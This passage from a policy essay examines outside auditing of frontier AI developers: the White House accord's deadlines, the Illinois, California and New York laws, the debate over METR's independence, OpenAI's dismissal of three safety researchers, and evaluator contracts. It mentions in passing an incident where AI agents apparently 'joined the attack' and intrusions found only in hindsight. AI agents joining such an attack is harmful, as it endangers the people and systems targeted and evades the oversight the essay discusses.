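The accord originally set no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the resulting White House statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

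Oddly, a company must hire an auditor to check its controls a month before it must have minimum standards for them. Hiring the auditor early could be useful if the auditor helps the company see what it needs to measure. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge work that is partly its own, as some firms did under New York's hiring law.

The wording has also changed since September, when the accord called for companies to "partner with" an auditor who would assess their controls. The December statement has them "hire" one "to monitor model safety". That sounds more demanding than checking that controls work as intended, but a press statement is weak evidence that the task has grown. The word "hire" also makes it clearer that this would be a second-party auditor, rated 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, like HireVue's auditor.

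Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date applies to the audits themselves. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty and that the "critical areas" the controls must cover are undefined. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That may help the companies agree on common standards, but it also gives the industry a single voice in setting them.

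### What state laws require

Illinois is the only state that has passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that dislikes its first audit can look for another auditor but, unlike under the accord, cannot stop having audits.

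California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

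New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act*, an article in The Paypers. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That fine is small for companies of this size, so the publicity may concern them more.

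An incident report covers only problems that have already happened and that the company has noticed. Anthropic did not notice its first three intrusions until it went back and looked, so even a 72-hour deadline would not have produced a prompt report. An auditor with access to the test records could have found them earlier. But a yearly audit can miss an incident that happens the following week, and Illinois's first audits are still more than a year away.

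### The dispute over METR

Because of the accord and the Illinois law, developers will look for outsiders who can do this work, and METR is one of the few with a record of it. That has brought METR scrutiny. Critics point to its ties to the companies it evaluates and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on AI risk. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, and the founders of both organizations, Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano of the Center, used to work at OpenAI.

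An evaluator who shares a movement's fear of catastrophe may exaggerate a model's dangers, while one with friends at the company may play them down. These biases do not cancel out, because each could affect a different finding. Published methods and data would let readers who suspect either bias check the work.

METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them. This makes it more financially independent than an accounting firm paid by the client it audits, and removes the most obvious reason to please a developer. But METR cannot work without access, which a developer can refuse for the next evaluation. It also uses Anthropic's offices and tools, so it can still depend on a company's goodwill.

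The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how much this dependence matters. Despite OpenAI's restrictions, METR and Redwood Research published the number of agents that had joined the attack, which was embarrassing for the company. But outsiders cannot know what those restrictions kept out of the report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

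The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has a legitimate interest in controlling how employees share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in, and the researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their work required. The public evidence does not show which of these mattered more to OpenAI. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about communication with an evaluator may say less to the next evaluator.

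*Frontier AI Auditing* lists interviews with staff among the things an auditor needs, but these are of little use if employees are afraid to speak. California's whistleblower protections may not help, because they cover reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator. A contract could address this by naming the employees who may speak to the auditor, saying what they may share and forbidding the company to punish them for it. It would also make the rules clear to employees who want to follow them.

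### Who writes the evaluator's contract

In October 2026, Evelyn Aswad, a law professor, raised questions in *Just Security* about the terms Anthropic sets for outside evaluators. These terms matter more as evaluators move into the company's offices, where they can see much more and may have to keep much more of it secret.

An evaluator under such a contract needs to know whether the company can delay or edit a report, or end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. The public needs to know too, because readers of a report that omits a problem can't tell whether the evaluator missed it or had to leave it out. The Pymetrics auditors published their contract, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish theirs. The White House accord doesn't require this, so each of the six companies can agree terms with an auditor by 31 December and keep them private.
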